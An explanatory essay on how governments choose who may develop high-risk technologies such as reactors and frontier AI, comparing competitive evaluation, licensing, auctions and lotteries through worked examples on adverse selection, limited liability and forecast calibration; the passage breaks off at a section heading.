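# Choosing who may develop high-risk technologies: competitive evaluation, auctions and regulatory licensing compared

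## What are the ways of choosing who may develop a high-risk technology?

A high-risk technology is one whose failure or misuse can injure many people who had no part in building it. Nuclear reactors and airliners are familiar examples, and many researchers now include frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. The firm that builds such a technology keeps most of the profit, while other people suffer much of the damage from an accident. Economists call that damage an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to someone other than the organisation that causes it.

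Because of that gap, governments often decide who may go ahead. The four basic procedures for doing so are competitive evaluation, regulatory licensing, auction and lottery. They differ in what the official in charge sees, what an applicant can do to improve its chances, and who decides how many applicants win.

### The four procedures

Competitive evaluation means ranking applicants against each other, on their plans, records or trial performance, for a number of places fixed in advance. The most common form is the beauty contest, in which applicants write proposals and officials score them. The US version for radio licences was the comparative hearing. Britain awarded its second-generation mobile phone licences by beauty contest. Firms sent business plans to a government committee, which picked those that best met published criteria (Binmore and Klemperer, 2002, *The Biggest Auction Ever*).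 The committee judges firms on documents the firms have written themselves. Binmore and Klemperer, who led the team advising on Britain's auction of third-generation licences, ask how a firm could guarantee prices five to twenty years ahead for products nobody can yet imagine, and how a government would enforce the promise.

The organiser can also rank applicants by trial, setting them all the same problem, such as a simulated reactor fault, and comparing how their strategies perform. This lets the official judge what applicants do rather than what they write. However, each applicant controls its strategy, including how much risk to take during the trial, and rare failures can easily stay hidden. A strategy that ends in disaster one time in ten has a 90% chance of getting through a single run safely and a 12% chance of getting through twenty.

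Under regulatory licensing, the regulator writes a standard, judges each applicant against it rather than against other applicants, and admits everyone who passes, so nobody directly fixes the number of winners. US reactor licences are an example. Under the United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), the commission in charge issues them "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants whose activities serve a useful purpose, who are equipped to observe its safety standards and agree to do so, and who agree to supply technical data. Most of the tests and safety arguments that such a regulator sees come from the applicant. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* bases its theory of approval on this imbalance in information. In the theory, an uninformed regulator can veto what a better-informed firm submits, and the firm can run publicly observable experiments before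 submitting.

In an auction the seller fixes the number of rights and gives them to whoever offers the best price. The seller needs to observe only the bids, which the applicants control. A bid costs the winner money, unlike a promise in a business plan, so it can reveal information that officials lack. Before the British sale of third-generation licences, advisers thought one of the three smaller licences was worth a little less than the other two, but the bidding showed otherwise. However, Cramton (2002), in *Spectrum Auctions*, points out that a standard auction at best finds the highest private value, which need not be the highest social value. Cramton was writing about market power, where a licence may be worth more to an incumbent because it keeps a rival out. Danger to outsiders also makes private value differ from social value.

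A lottery picks winners at random. The organiser decides how many winners there will be and learns almost nothing about the applicants. Applicants control only whether they enter and how often, but they can still exploit this. According to Cramton, US lotteries for cellular licences drew over 400,000 applications.

Governments often combine these methods. Bauer's *Spectrum Auctions, Pricing and Network Expansion in Wireless Telecommunications* describes the traditional practice for radio licences: applicants first had to meet legal, technical and business qualifications, and officials then held a beauty contest if there were competing applications. Requiring applicants to meet a minimum standard before they may compete is called prequalification. Kay's *Beauty and the bidder* gives another example of a mixed approach, the franchise to run Britain's National Lottery, where competence and integrity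 count alongside the money raised for good causes.

### Selection quality, gaming and two kinds of error

Selection quality is how close a procedure comes to picking the organisation with the greatest expected benefit after subtracting expected harm to others. Gaming means raising one's chance of being selected without becoming a better choice, for example by hiring a better proposal writer. Installing a working safety system is not gaming, even if the firm does it only to win.

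A selector can err by admitting an unfit applicant (a false approval) or by refusing or delaying a fit one (a false rejection). The labels "Type I" and "Type II" error are best avoided here because Carpenter and Ting call approving a bad product a Type I error, while Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, call approving a bad project a Type II error.

Sah and Stiglitz showed how the number of approvals required affects the balance between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. Suppose a reviewer recognises a good project 80% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 20% of the time. If either of two independent reviewers can approve a project, 96% of good projects and 36% of bad ones get through. If both must approve, the figures fall to 64% and 4%. Requiring both approvals is worthwhile when, among projects on which the reviewers disagree, the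 expected loss from the bad ones exceeds the expected gain from the good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the same trade-off in committees of a fixed size, where requiring a wider consensus reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

### Approving a product or approving an organisation

The selector must also decide what to judge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that US aviation regulators approve the design of an aircraft and its parts with a type certificate, and the manufacture of copies with a separate production certificate. The reactor statute goes further towards judging people, because it requires applicants to be equipped to follow the safety rules.

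How much the choice of developer matters depends on whether the danger lies in the product itself. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) contrast drugs with banks. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions will not, in most circumstances, make it riskier, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They argue that frontier AI is more like banking. A developer might let a foreign power steal a dangerous algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and no test of a model would reveal either weakness. They would therefore base the threshold for regulation on company spending, for instance $1 billion a year on AI research and development, rather than on the computing power used to train a model, which a firm can try to keep just below the limit. *The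 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a wider range of triggers: properties of the developer, the cost of the model, its measured abilities, or its impact, such as the number of commercial users.

US policy in 2026 contains both approaches. Lawfare, a legal-affairs outlet, says the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body whose rules would bind all frontier AI developers. The advocacy group ARI, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says the administration regularly blocks releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified, which amounts to a gate on products.

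A weakness of approving the organisation is that the managers who earned the approval can leave. A US reactor licence may run for forty years, longer than most management teams last.

### Three firms and one dangerous project

Suppose three firms want to develop the same technology. A disaster at any of them would cause outsiders harm of 2,000, measured in the same units as profit.

| Firm | Expected profit | Chance of disaster | Expected outside harm | Net benefit |
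|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1% | 20 | 80 |
| B | 120 | 5% | 100 | 20 |
| C | 150 | 10% | 200 | -50 |

If the firms do not have to pay for the harm, C wins the auction because it can outbid the others, even though society would be better off with no project than with C's. An official who ranks the firms accurately picks A. A regulator who licenses every firm with a disaster risk of 6% or less admits A and B. A lottery for one place yields about 17 on average.

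The 6% ceiling happens to give the right decisions for these firms. With a 4% ceiling, the regulator would reject B, and this false rejection would lose a net benefit of 20. Because the ceiling limits only risk, a fourth firm with a profit of 100 and a risk of 5.5% would pass, although its net benefit is -10.

C wins the auction because it does not expect to pay for the damage. If every firm had to pay in full, A would value the project at 80, B at 20, and C would not bid. The law can demand compensation, but under limited liability a firm cannot be made to pay more than it owns. If each firm owns 300, C expects to lose 10% of that, so the project is still worth 120 to C, compared with 105 to B and 97 to A, and C wins again. Lawyers and economists call a firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause judgment-proof. The auction may make the problem slightly worse. Binmore and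 Klemperer note that paying licence fees leaves firms poorer, and so perhaps more willing to break competition law if they think they are too poor to pay a fine, though they judged the effect small for telephone companies.

So far the official has known the true risks. Now let the firms state their own, with no way of checking.

- *Ranking.* C overtakes an honest A by claiming any risk below 3.5%. If all three claim 1%, their apparent net benefits are 80, 100 and 130, and the ranking picks C, exactly as the auction did.
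- *Licensing.* C needs a smaller lie, since claiming 6% is enough. A and B pass honestly and have no reason to lie. If the three can operate without cutting into each other's profits, C's entry halves the total net benefit from 100 to 50.
- *Auction.* Nothing changes, because nobody asked about risk. C wins without having to deceive anyone.
- *Lottery.* Lying about risk is pointless, but C can enter more often. If it gets ten applications into the draw against one each for A and B, the average result falls from about 17 to about -33.

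These procedures share a problem that economists call adverse selection, which is the tendency to attract or pick worse applicants because the people running the procedure cannot tell them from better ones. The auction also shows that a procedure can be hard to game and still lead to bad choices. Applicants gain nothing by misstating their risk in the auction, but only because risk does not affect who wins.

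### If nobody selects

Without any selection, A, B and C all go ahead. Each expects a profit and other people bear most of the risk, so none of them is making a mistake.

Better motives would not fully solve this. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine agents who care only about the common good, any one of whom can launch a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some independent error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for everybody. They call this the unilateralist's curse. If the project is harmful and each of *N* agents has a chance *p* of judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five firms and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With twenty firms it is 88%.

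It is closely related to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and has therefore probably overestimated it. Kay similarly argues that the successful bidder may be the most irrationally exuberant one.

The 41% figure assumes that the firms' errors are independent. If all five firms trust the same flawed safety study, they are right or wrong together and the chance stays at 10%. Real firms presumably fall somewhere in between. Bostrom and colleagues also note that giving the decision to one arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest, removes the curse. By that reasoning, a lottery for a single exclusive right has some merit even though it doesn't assess the firms, because it lowers the chance from 41% to 10%. National procedures help less when a technology has worldwide effects, because the country that rates the project most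 highly is the most likely to allow it.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect every kind of agent, because those who know they are fallible will hold back. Bostrom and colleagues had already calculated how much agents should hold back in a version of their model where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four. They doubt that people can often reason this way in practice, and a firm seeking profit has less reason to try.

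The other objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress began with mavericks acting against the opinion of their time, though they suspect that the successes are easier to remember than the failures. Free entry does help when a project is good. If five firms each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial project, and they decide independently, all five will reject it only once in 100,000 times. Having no selection therefore nearly eliminates false rejections but makes false approvals more common. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the proposed projects are harmful and how harmful they are. The past success of mavericks is evidence about a new technology only if the odds and the stakes are similar.

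### Why the evidence comes from radio, and where it stops

Radio spectrum licensing provides the best-documented comparison of these procedures. The United States used hearings, lotteries and auctions to award mobile phone licences in little more than a decade. Around 2000, other countries used different methods to license the same third-generation technology. According to Bauer's survey, France and Finland held competitive evaluations, known as beauty contests, while other countries held auctions, and fees ranged from nothing in Finland to almost $1,948 per subscriber in Germany. There is no comparable natural experiment for reactors or aircraft.

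Spectrum is a limited guide to high-risk technologies because it is not very dangerous. Users do interfere with each other, which is an externality, but a badly used frequency mostly wastes value and rarely causes a disaster. Resale can also partly correct a mistake in awarding spectrum licences, whereas it cannot undo a reactor accident. Many winners of the US cellular lotteries could not run a network and sold their licences to capable firms, although this took years.

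In the three-firm example, spectrum corresponds to an outside harm close to zero. Firm C is then the best choice, with a net benefit near 150, and an auction correctly selects it. If the harm rises while the disaster chances stay the same, C remains the best choice until the harm reaches about 556, above which A is better. The good record of spectrum auctions comes from cases where the harm is below that level.

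## Does an auction give a dangerous project to the safest firm?

The usual argument for auctions is that the firm that can make the best use of a right can afford to pay the most for it. Suppose one firm would earn 100 from a licence and another would earn 80. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each firm does best by bidding exactly what the licence is worth to it. If it bids less, it might lose a licence it could have bought at a profit, and if it bids more, it might win at a loss. The first firm therefore wins and pays 80, and the government has found the better firm without having to understand the business. The economist Harold Demsetz made the classic version of this argument in 1968. Janssen and Karamychev (2007), in *Do Auctions Select Efficient Firms?*, summarise it as the claim that when firms compete for a monopoly, the one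 with the lowest costs wins.

Governments also use auctions to buy things, which economists call procurement. In these auctions the lowest bidder wins, and in the second-price version the winner is paid the amount of the second-lowest bid. Several of the models below concern procurement, but the same logic applies when the government is selling, with the signs reversed.

In both kinds of auction, the firm with the most to gain wins. It may have the most to gain because its costs are low, but also because it minds risk less than its rivals, owns too little to be worth suing, or plans to do the work badly. The bid does not show which of these reasons apply.

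### Bold firms outbid cautious ones

Take a licence that will bring in either 200 or nothing, with equal chances. On average it is worth 100, but a firm that dislikes risk will pay less than that. Under the textbook assumption of constant absolute risk aversion, which means that a firm's dislike of a gamble does not depend on how rich it is, a firm with risk aversion *r* will pay at most

*v* = −(1/*r*) ln[(1 + e^(−200*r*))/2].

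A fairly bold firm with *r* = 0.002 will pay up to 90, and a cautious one with *r* = 0.01 will pay up to 57. The bold firm wins and pays 57, even though both would earn the same from the licence.

In *Selection effects in auctions for monopoly rights*, Janssen and Karamychev (2007) prove that if profits are uncertain and firms differ in their attitude to risk, an auction of a single licence selects the least risk-averse bidder. The result depends on uncertainty, because if all firms knew the licence would bring in 100, they would all bid 100 and their attitudes to risk would not matter. The effect should therefore be largest for new technologies, where nobody knows what the profits will be.

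It can also outweigh real differences in ability. Suppose the cautious firm is so good at the business that success would bring it 2,000 instead of 200. It still won't bid more than 69, because under this utility function the even chance of earning nothing caps its bid at (ln 2)/*r*. A more realistic function would let the bid rise further, but the example still shows that the more capable firm may not bid the most.

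In the model, the winner of the licence sets a higher price than an average firm would, or a larger output if firms choose output instead. The best price is higher when demand is strong than when it is weak, and the winner gives less weight to weak demand because it is the firm least troubled by a possible large loss. Such a firm also seems likely to spend less on preventing a large loss, but the model doesn't prove this because it doesn't include harm to people.

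The result also requires firms to differ in their attitude to risk, which many economists would doubt, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies. In *Auctions, Market Prices and the Risk Attitude Effect*, Janssen and Karamychev (2005) cite research on gold mining by Peter Tufano, who argued that managers whose fortunes depend on the firm's performance may act cautiously even when the owners would not. Pay schemes differ between firms, so how cautiously firms behave can differ too.

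With several licences, the outcome depends on how the winners compete afterwards. If they compete on price and the uncertainty is small, the boldest firms still win. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, the most cautious firms sometimes win, because every firm would rather share a market with cautious rivals who produce little.

Janssen and Karamychev (2010) explain in *Do Auctions Select Efficient Firms?* that the same preference for weak rivals can defeat Demsetz's argument when firms differ in cost rather than boldness. An efficient firm earns more than an inefficient one against any given set of rivals. But costs in an industry often move together, so a firm with low costs will expect its rivals to have low costs too. It therefore expects tough competition in the market and lowers its bid. Even if costs are unrelated, in an auction where efficient firms bid more, a strong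 firm that only just wins will face other strong firms, because all the winners have outbid the same losing firm.

In the working paper, Janssen and Karamychev work out when this breaks the link between efficiency and bids, assuming that firms choose quantities. If costs are independent, bids can't rise steadily with efficiency when the price elasticity of demand is between 1/*n* and 2/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of licences. For four licences, this is the narrow range in which a 10% price rise reduces sales by between 2.5% and 4%. The problem is worse when costs are closely correlated. In one case they construct, with at least three licences and one more bidder than licences, the least efficient firms always win. Demsetz's result is therefore safest for a single licence, and an official who auctions several to keep some competition is less assured that the most efficient firms will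 win.

### Firms with nothing to lose

The first section's example held each firm's danger fixed. In reality a firm decides how careful to be, and that decision depends on how much an accident would cost it. Ganuza and Gomez (2014), in *Procurement and Accidents*, put this decision inside a procurement auction. Their model runs as follows:

1. Firms bid for a job. The lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid.
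2. The winner chooses a level of care *x*, which costs it *x*. The chance of an accident is 1 − √*x*, so a firm that takes no care is certain to have one. An accident does harm of 1.
3. After an accident, a court compares the firm's care with a legal standard. A firm that met the standard pays nothing. A firm that fell short owes damages of 1, but it can't pay more than it has, which is its assets plus its margin on the contract (the price minus the production cost).

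A firm that ignores the standard and would actually lose *z* in an accident chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize (1 − √*x*)*z* + *x*. It spends *x* = *z*²/4, which gives an accident chance of 1 − *z*/2 and an expected cost to the firm of *z* − *z*²/4. A firm that would have to pay for the whole harm (*z* = 1) spends 0.25 on care and has an accident half the time. That spending is also best for society, because further care would cost more than the harm it prevented. A firm with only 0.2 to lose spends 0.01 and has an accident 90% of the time.

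Two firms now compete, each with a production cost of 2. One has assets of 1 and the other has none. The legal standard is 1, and neither firm finds it worth meeting, since ignoring it costs at most 0.75.

The richer firm would lose 1 in an accident, so it needs 0.75 on top of its production cost and bids 2.75. The penniless firm is willing to bid 2, because at that price it would have no margin for a court to take and an accident would cost it nothing. It wins and receives 2.75. It could now lose its margin of 0.75 in an accident, so it takes some care, but its accident chance is still 62.5%, compared with 50% for the richer firm.

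These figures correct an error in the 2014 draft, which gives the richer firm's bid as 3. The draft's formula for the margin a firm needs, √(4*l*) − *l* for a firm with assets *l*, only works for assets up to 0.25. For a firm with assets of 1, it implies damages of 2 for a harm of 1, but the model caps damages at the harm. The error matters because at a price of 3 the penniless firm would have a margin of 1 to lose and would be just as careful as its rival, so the example would show no loss of safety. With damages capped at the harm, the conclusion that Ganuza and Gomez draw from the example is right.

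The standard of 1 is also strange because it is four times the ideal level of care, and elsewhere Ganuza and Gomez rule out standards above the ideal. The auction looks worse with a standard of 0.25, the ideal level. The richer firm would obey that standard and bid 2.25. The penniless firm would win at that price. With only 0.25 to lose, it would find it slightly cheaper to ignore the standard than to obey it, and would have an accident 87.5% of the time.

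Under the 0.25 standard, care plus expected harm comes to 0.89 with the penniless firm and 0.75 with the richer one. The auction picks the wrong firm when the penniless firm's production cost is between about 0.02 below its rival's and 0.25 above it. If its production cost is more than about 0.02 below its rival's, the penniless firm is the better choice, because its margin is then large enough that it obeys the standard to protect it.

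More competition doesn't make the project safer. With a second penniless firm in the auction, the price falls to 2 and the winner has no margin to lose, so it takes no care and an accident is certain. Ganuza and Gomez point out more generally that when production costs are equal, the poorest bidder wins, so adding bidders can lower the winner's wealth but can't raise it.

### The liability curse

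Ganuza and Gomez show that when a government demands more care to prevent accidents, the policy can backfire, an effect they call the liability curse.

Suppose one firm has assets of 1 and no production cost, while the other has no assets and a production cost of 1/9 + ε, for some small ε. If the standard is 1/9, the richer firm obeys it and bids 1/9. The penniless firm ignores the standard and bids its production cost, which is slightly higher. The richer firm wins, and the chance of an accident is 1 − √(1/9), or about 67%.

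If the standard rises to 1/9 + 2ε, the richer firm still intends to obey, so it raises its bid to 1/9 + 2ε. The penniless firm never intended to obey, so its bid stays at 1/9 + ε, and this time it wins. Its margin is ε, and its chance of an accident is 1 − ε/2.

With ε = 0.01, the standard rises from 0.111 to 0.131 and the chance of an accident from 67% to 99.5%. The new winner is poorer and less careful than the old winner, and its production cost is 0.121, compared with zero for the old winner.

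The stricter rule raises costs only for firms that obey it. The numbers in the example are chosen so that a tiny change tips the result, and most changes in a standard will have less effect. Ganuza and Gomez prove that under their assumptions a stricter standard never brings in a winner who is richer or has lower costs, but it can either increase or reduce accidents. In the earlier example, where the penniless firm wins under either standard, a standard of 1 gives fewer accidents than a standard of 0.25 because it pushes up the richer firm's bid, which gives the winner a bigger margin to lose. In the abstract of the published version, Ganuza and Gómez (2020), in *Procurement and Accidents*, say only that tougher standards "may lead to worse allocations".

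In the example, the richer firm wins only if the standard stays below about 0.12, less than half the ideal level. The official has to choose between holding a good firm to a lax standard and setting a strict standard under which the winner is a firm that will ignore it. Strict liability, where a firm pays for every accident however careful it was, selects firms no better than any negligence standard does, and often worse, because a solvent firm can't avoid paying damages by taking care.

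All this assumes that the authorities examine the firm's care only after an accident. A regulator who inspects beforehand and can stop the work isn't limited to taking the firm's money, so the result doesn't count against strict licensing standards enforced in advance.

### Why a noisy contest or a lottery can do better

If the auction favours the wrong firm, an official may do better by giving price less weight, even without any idea which firm is safer. Ganuza and Gomez consider a "generic contest" in which each firm's score is based half on price and half on something irrelevant, such as a random number or a committee's rating of its brochure. The winner receives the highest price at which it would still have come first. A firm's bid therefore affects whether it wins but not what it receives, so firms bid exactly as they would in the auction.

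In the two-firm example with the standard of 1, let the irrelevant mark be a random number between 0 and 4. Using the corrected bids of 2.75 and 2, the procedures compare like this:

| Procedure | Chance that the penniless firm wins | Average price | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 100% | 2.75 | 62.5% |
| Noisy contest | 67% | 3.71 | 55.6% |
| Lottery at a fixed price of 2.75 | 50% | 2.75 | 56.3% |
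| Lottery at a fixed price of 3 | 50% | 3.00 | 50% |

The noisy contest reduces accidents because the richer firm sometimes wins, and because the penniless firm, when it wins, is usually paid more and so has more to lose in an accident. But the buyer pays 0.96 more on average to avoid 0.07 of expected harm. For society, most of that extra payment is a transfer to the contractor rather than a waste, though taxpayers may still count it as a loss.

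The lottery does better here. At the same price as the auction, it achieves nearly the same safety as the noisy contest, and at a price of 3 even the penniless firm takes full care. However, the official has to know what price to offer, because at 2.70 the richer firm would turn down the job and the penniless one would get it.

A lottery also attracts hopeless applicants, as the US cellular lotteries did. If ten penniless firms enter alongside the richer one and the price is 2.75, the chance of an accident rises to 61%. That is still well below the 100% chance under the auction when there are two or more penniless bidders.

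A high price makes a firm more careful only if the money stays in the firm, where a court can reach it. If the owners pay themselves the margin as dividends, the firm is penniless again. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, give the example of Thames Water, Britain's largest privatised water company, which admitted failing to make required investments in sewage treatment because it spent the revenue on debt payments and dividends.

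The lottery's advantage also depends on the two firms having the same production cost. If the penniless firm could do the job for 1 less, it would have a margin of 1.75 in the auction, take full care and be the right choice. A lottery would then waste 0.5 on average, because it would give the job to the more expensive firm half the time.

Changing the type of auction might help a little. Parlane (2003) found that among efficient auctions that pay only the winner, bankruptcy is least likely in a first-price auction, where the winner is paid what it bid. But Ganuza and Gomez suspect, without having proved it for every format, that any auction in which better bids win more often will favour firms with few assets.

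### No procedure can favour a solvency it cannot see

Burguet, Ganuza and Hauk (2012), in *Limited liability and mechanism design in procurement*, prove that no procedure can give the solvent firm a better chance than a lottery would if the official cannot observe the firms' finances.

The result covers every incentive-compatible mechanism. A mechanism is any rule that turns the firms' messages into a winner and a price, and it is incentive-compatible if each firm does best by telling the truth. Considering only truthful mechanisms rules out no achievable outcome. If firms would lie under some rule, the official could instead ask for the truth, work out what each firm would have said, and apply the original rule to those messages.

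In the model, all firms face the same production cost, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Nobody knows the cost until after the contract is signed. The winner finishes the job if its assets and the price together cover the cost. Otherwise it goes bankrupt and loses its assets. A firm with assets of 0.5 won't accept a price below 0.5, the average cost. A firm with assets of 0.18 will accept as little as 0.42, and one with 0.08 will accept 0.32. A firm with no assets will accept any positive price, since it makes a profit if the cost is low and loses nothing if the cost is high.

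Suppose the official tries to favour solvent firms by offering a choice of two deals. The first, meant for solvent firms, is an 80% chance of the contract at a price of 0.6. The second, meant for weak firms, is a 20% chance at a price of 0.8. A firm with assets of 0.5 expects a profit of 0.08 from the first deal and 0.06 from the second, so it takes the first. But a penniless firm expects 0.144 from the first and 0.064 from the second, so it takes the first as well.

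The problem remains with other numbers. To give solvent firms a better chance of winning, the official has to pair that chance with a lower price, or every firm would choose it. But a lower price hurts most when costs turn out high, which is when a weak firm goes bankrupt and leaves the loss to others. So if a solvent firm would accept a lower price for a better chance of winning, a weak firm would too. As a firm's assets rise, its chance of winning can therefore stay the same or fall, but not rise.

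An official who wants the winner to be solvent can do no better than to fix a price and draw lots, which gives every firm the same chance. Burguet and colleagues find that this lottery is the best procedure overall when bankruptcy is costly enough. An appendix to the Ganuza and Gomez draft proves that the same limit holds in the accident model when production costs are equal, so neither random procedure in the table gets the penniless firm's chance of winning below 50%.

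Less competition can save the buyer money when bankruptcy adds nothing to its costs. In an example from the 2009 draft, Burguet and colleagues suppose that 80% of firms have assets of 0.5, 10% have 0.3 and 10% have none. If firms with no assets still come first but lots decide between the other two groups, the expected profit per bidder falls from 0.0109 to 0.0065. If instead 80% of firms have no assets and the middle group has 0.1, the ordinary auction is slightly cheaper.

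The theorem leaves out differences in efficiency, which auctions are good at finding, and Burguet and colleagues say that the results need careful handling where these differences are large. It also excludes rules that make losing bidders pay. Most importantly, it assumes that the official learns about a firm's finances only from what the firm chooses to report. It therefore applies to a beauty contest that scores unaudited financial statements, but not when the official can check the accounts or ask for evidence that a weak firm could not produce.

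### Low bids and bad work

Hidden finances are one case of a more general difficulty, which is that a buyer may be unable to observe the quality of what it is buying. Manelli and Vincent (1995) studied this problem in *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*. If good work costs more, the cheapest supplier may be the worst, and they wrote in an earlier abstract for the paper that auctions then typically deliver the lowest-quality object. They found that the best procedure is often to approach the suppliers in some order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer until one accepts. If the price is high enough for good suppliers to accept, the buyer gets average quality instead of the worst.

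*Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns* (Lopomo, Persico and Villa, 2023) covers the cases in between, where quality is a concern but price still matters. The working-paper version gives a simple example with two suppliers, each with a cost *c* between 0 and 1, whose work is worth 4*c* − 2*c*² to the buyer. A supplier with a cost of 0 produces something worthless, and the surplus of value over cost peaks at 1.125 when the cost is 0.75. An auction gives an expected surplus of 0.67, while picking a supplier at random gives 0.83.

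The buyer's share is 0.33 with either an auction or a lottery, because the buyer gets better work from a lottery but pays more for it. The buyer does best with a mixture of the two, which Lopomo and colleagues call a lowball lottery auction. This is a second-price auction with a minimum bid, in which the buyer draws lots if several firms bid the minimum. With a minimum of 0.75, the buyer's share rises to 0.37. *Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) extends this to cases where concern about quality is concentrated in the middle of the price range. The best auction then forbids bids within certain intervals, so that firms compete on price only where competition does little harm to quality.

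Burguet and colleagues argue against a minimum bid. In their model it never helps a buyer who bears no extra cost from bankruptcy, though a maximum price may. Lopomo and colleagues treat a firm's quality as fixed, so the minimum bid only changes who wins. In Burguet and colleagues' model, a higher price also makes the winner less likely to go bankrupt, and firms profit from the possibility of bankruptcy, so the whole schedule of prices matters. The right remedy therefore depends on which problem the buyer has. When bankruptcy is very costly, a fixed price and a random draw can be the best choice in both models.

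Some practical evidence comes from Italian public works. Lopomo and colleagues cite work by Francesco Decarolis that compared ordinary auctions with a format that discards extreme bids and so picks the winner more or less at random. Delays and cost overruns tended to be lower under the nearly random format. These are measures of ordinary quality, not of disasters, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

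Estache and colleagues favour wider trials of lotteries but note that contractors keep more of the money under them, which may be hard to defend in public. Officials may also prefer a lowest-price rule because it leaves little room for favouritism. Nicola Persico, one of the three who proposed the lowball lottery, says in Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned about Quality* that lowest-price rules attract "fly-by-night operations starting up with a post-office box".

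An auction is still the right choice if each extra dollar spent on the work adds less than a dollar to its value, because the cheapest supplier then gives the largest surplus and a standard auction selects that supplier. An auction also works if skill makes a firm both cheaper and safer, as it might where accidents come more from sloppy management than from saving on equipment.

### How much must a bidder own?

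Auctions can also work for dangerous projects if every bidder can pay for the damage. In the Ganuza and Gomez example, assets of only 0.25 are enough under the standard of 1. A firm with that much bids 2.75, the same as the firm with assets of 1. At that price, its assets and its margin of 0.75 together cover the whole harm, so it has as much reason to be careful as the richer firm. If every bidder had assets of at least 0.25, the firm with the lowest production cost would win and take the ideal amount of care.

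Assets worth a quarter of the harm are enough in the example only because accidents are so frequent. The price has to include 0.75 to cover care and expected damages, and this money can be seized after an accident. If a careful firm instead has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and spends another 1% of the possible harm on care, its price has to include only 2% of the harm to cover care and expected damages. The firm would then need assets worth the other 98% to face the full cost of an accident.

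Governments can require minimum assets or a surety bond (a guarantee from a bank or insurer), but these work only if the firm or its guarantor can pay for the harm. If the possible harm exceeds every bidder's wealth, every firm is partly judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. Among firms with equal costs, the auction then favours the poorest, unless the legal standard is cheap enough that they all comply.

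## Is a comparison of applicants harder to fool than a pass mark?

In the three-firm example, firm C won the ranking or qualified for a licence just by understating its chance of a disaster, because the official couldn't check it. Suppose each applicant must instead forecast events the official will later see, such as whether a prototype will survive a test or how often a valve will fail. A firm that understands its technology should forecast better than one that doesn't.

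Since the 1980s, economists and statisticians have studied whether an ignorant forecaster can look as good as an expert, usually with weather forecasting as their example. The answer depends on whether the official judges one forecaster alone or compares several.

### Calibration

A single probability forecast is hard to prove wrong. If a firm says that a valve has a 25% chance of failing and it fails, the firm may still have been right. With many forecasts the official can check calibration: among all the occasions when the forecaster said 25%, the event should have happened about 25% of the time. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure the error as

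*C* = Σ (*ρ*ₚ − *p*)² × *n*ₚ/*t*,

where *t* is the total number of forecasts, *n*ₚ is how often the forecaster said *p*, and *ρ*ₚ is the share of those times that the event happened. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero in the long run.

Calibration tests do catch poor forecasters who aren't trying to beat them. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. Pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

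But a calibrated forecaster may know very little. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. One who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet day is far more useful, yet has a worse calibration score (0.01 instead of 0).

An informed firm can exploit this. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) shows that an expert who has to stay calibrated can still replace different forecasts with their average. Suppose a firm knows that half its projects are safe and the other half have a 10% chance of disaster. If it reports a 5% chance for all of them, it stays calibrated, and every project falls below the 6% ceiling from the licensing example.

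### How an ignorant forecaster passes

Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing can also be calibrated, whatever the weather. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, gives a simple way to pass a rough version of the test. In this version, the forecaster says only 25% or 75%, and passes if it rains on at most half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days.

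1. Keep a count of the excess, which is how far the number of rainy days exceeds half of the 25% days.
2. Keep a count of the deficit, which is how far the number of rainy days falls short of half of the 75% days.
3. If there is no deficit, say 75%. If there is no excess, say 25%.
4. If there are both, choose at random. Say 25% with probability deficit/(deficit + excess), and otherwise say 75%.

For example, suppose the excess is 3 and the deficit is 1. The forecaster says 25% with probability 1/4 and 75% with probability 3/4. If it rains, there is a 1/4 chance that the excess grows by 1/2 and a 3/4 chance that the deficit shrinks by 1/2. Weighting each change by the current size of its count gives 3 × 1/4 × 1/2 for the excess and 1 × 3/4 × 1/2 for the deficit, so the two cancel, as they also do if it stays dry. No pattern of weather can make the errors grow steadily, and as a share of all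 days they shrink towards zero.

The random choice is essential because an opponent who controlled the weather and could predict the forecast would send rain whenever the forecast chance of rain was 25% and sunshine whenever it was 75%.

The same trick works on finer scales. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) shows that *N*³ forecasts are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/*N*, so an ignorant forecaster needs at most 1,000 forecasts to get the error down to 0.1.

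### Why the problem goes beyond calibration

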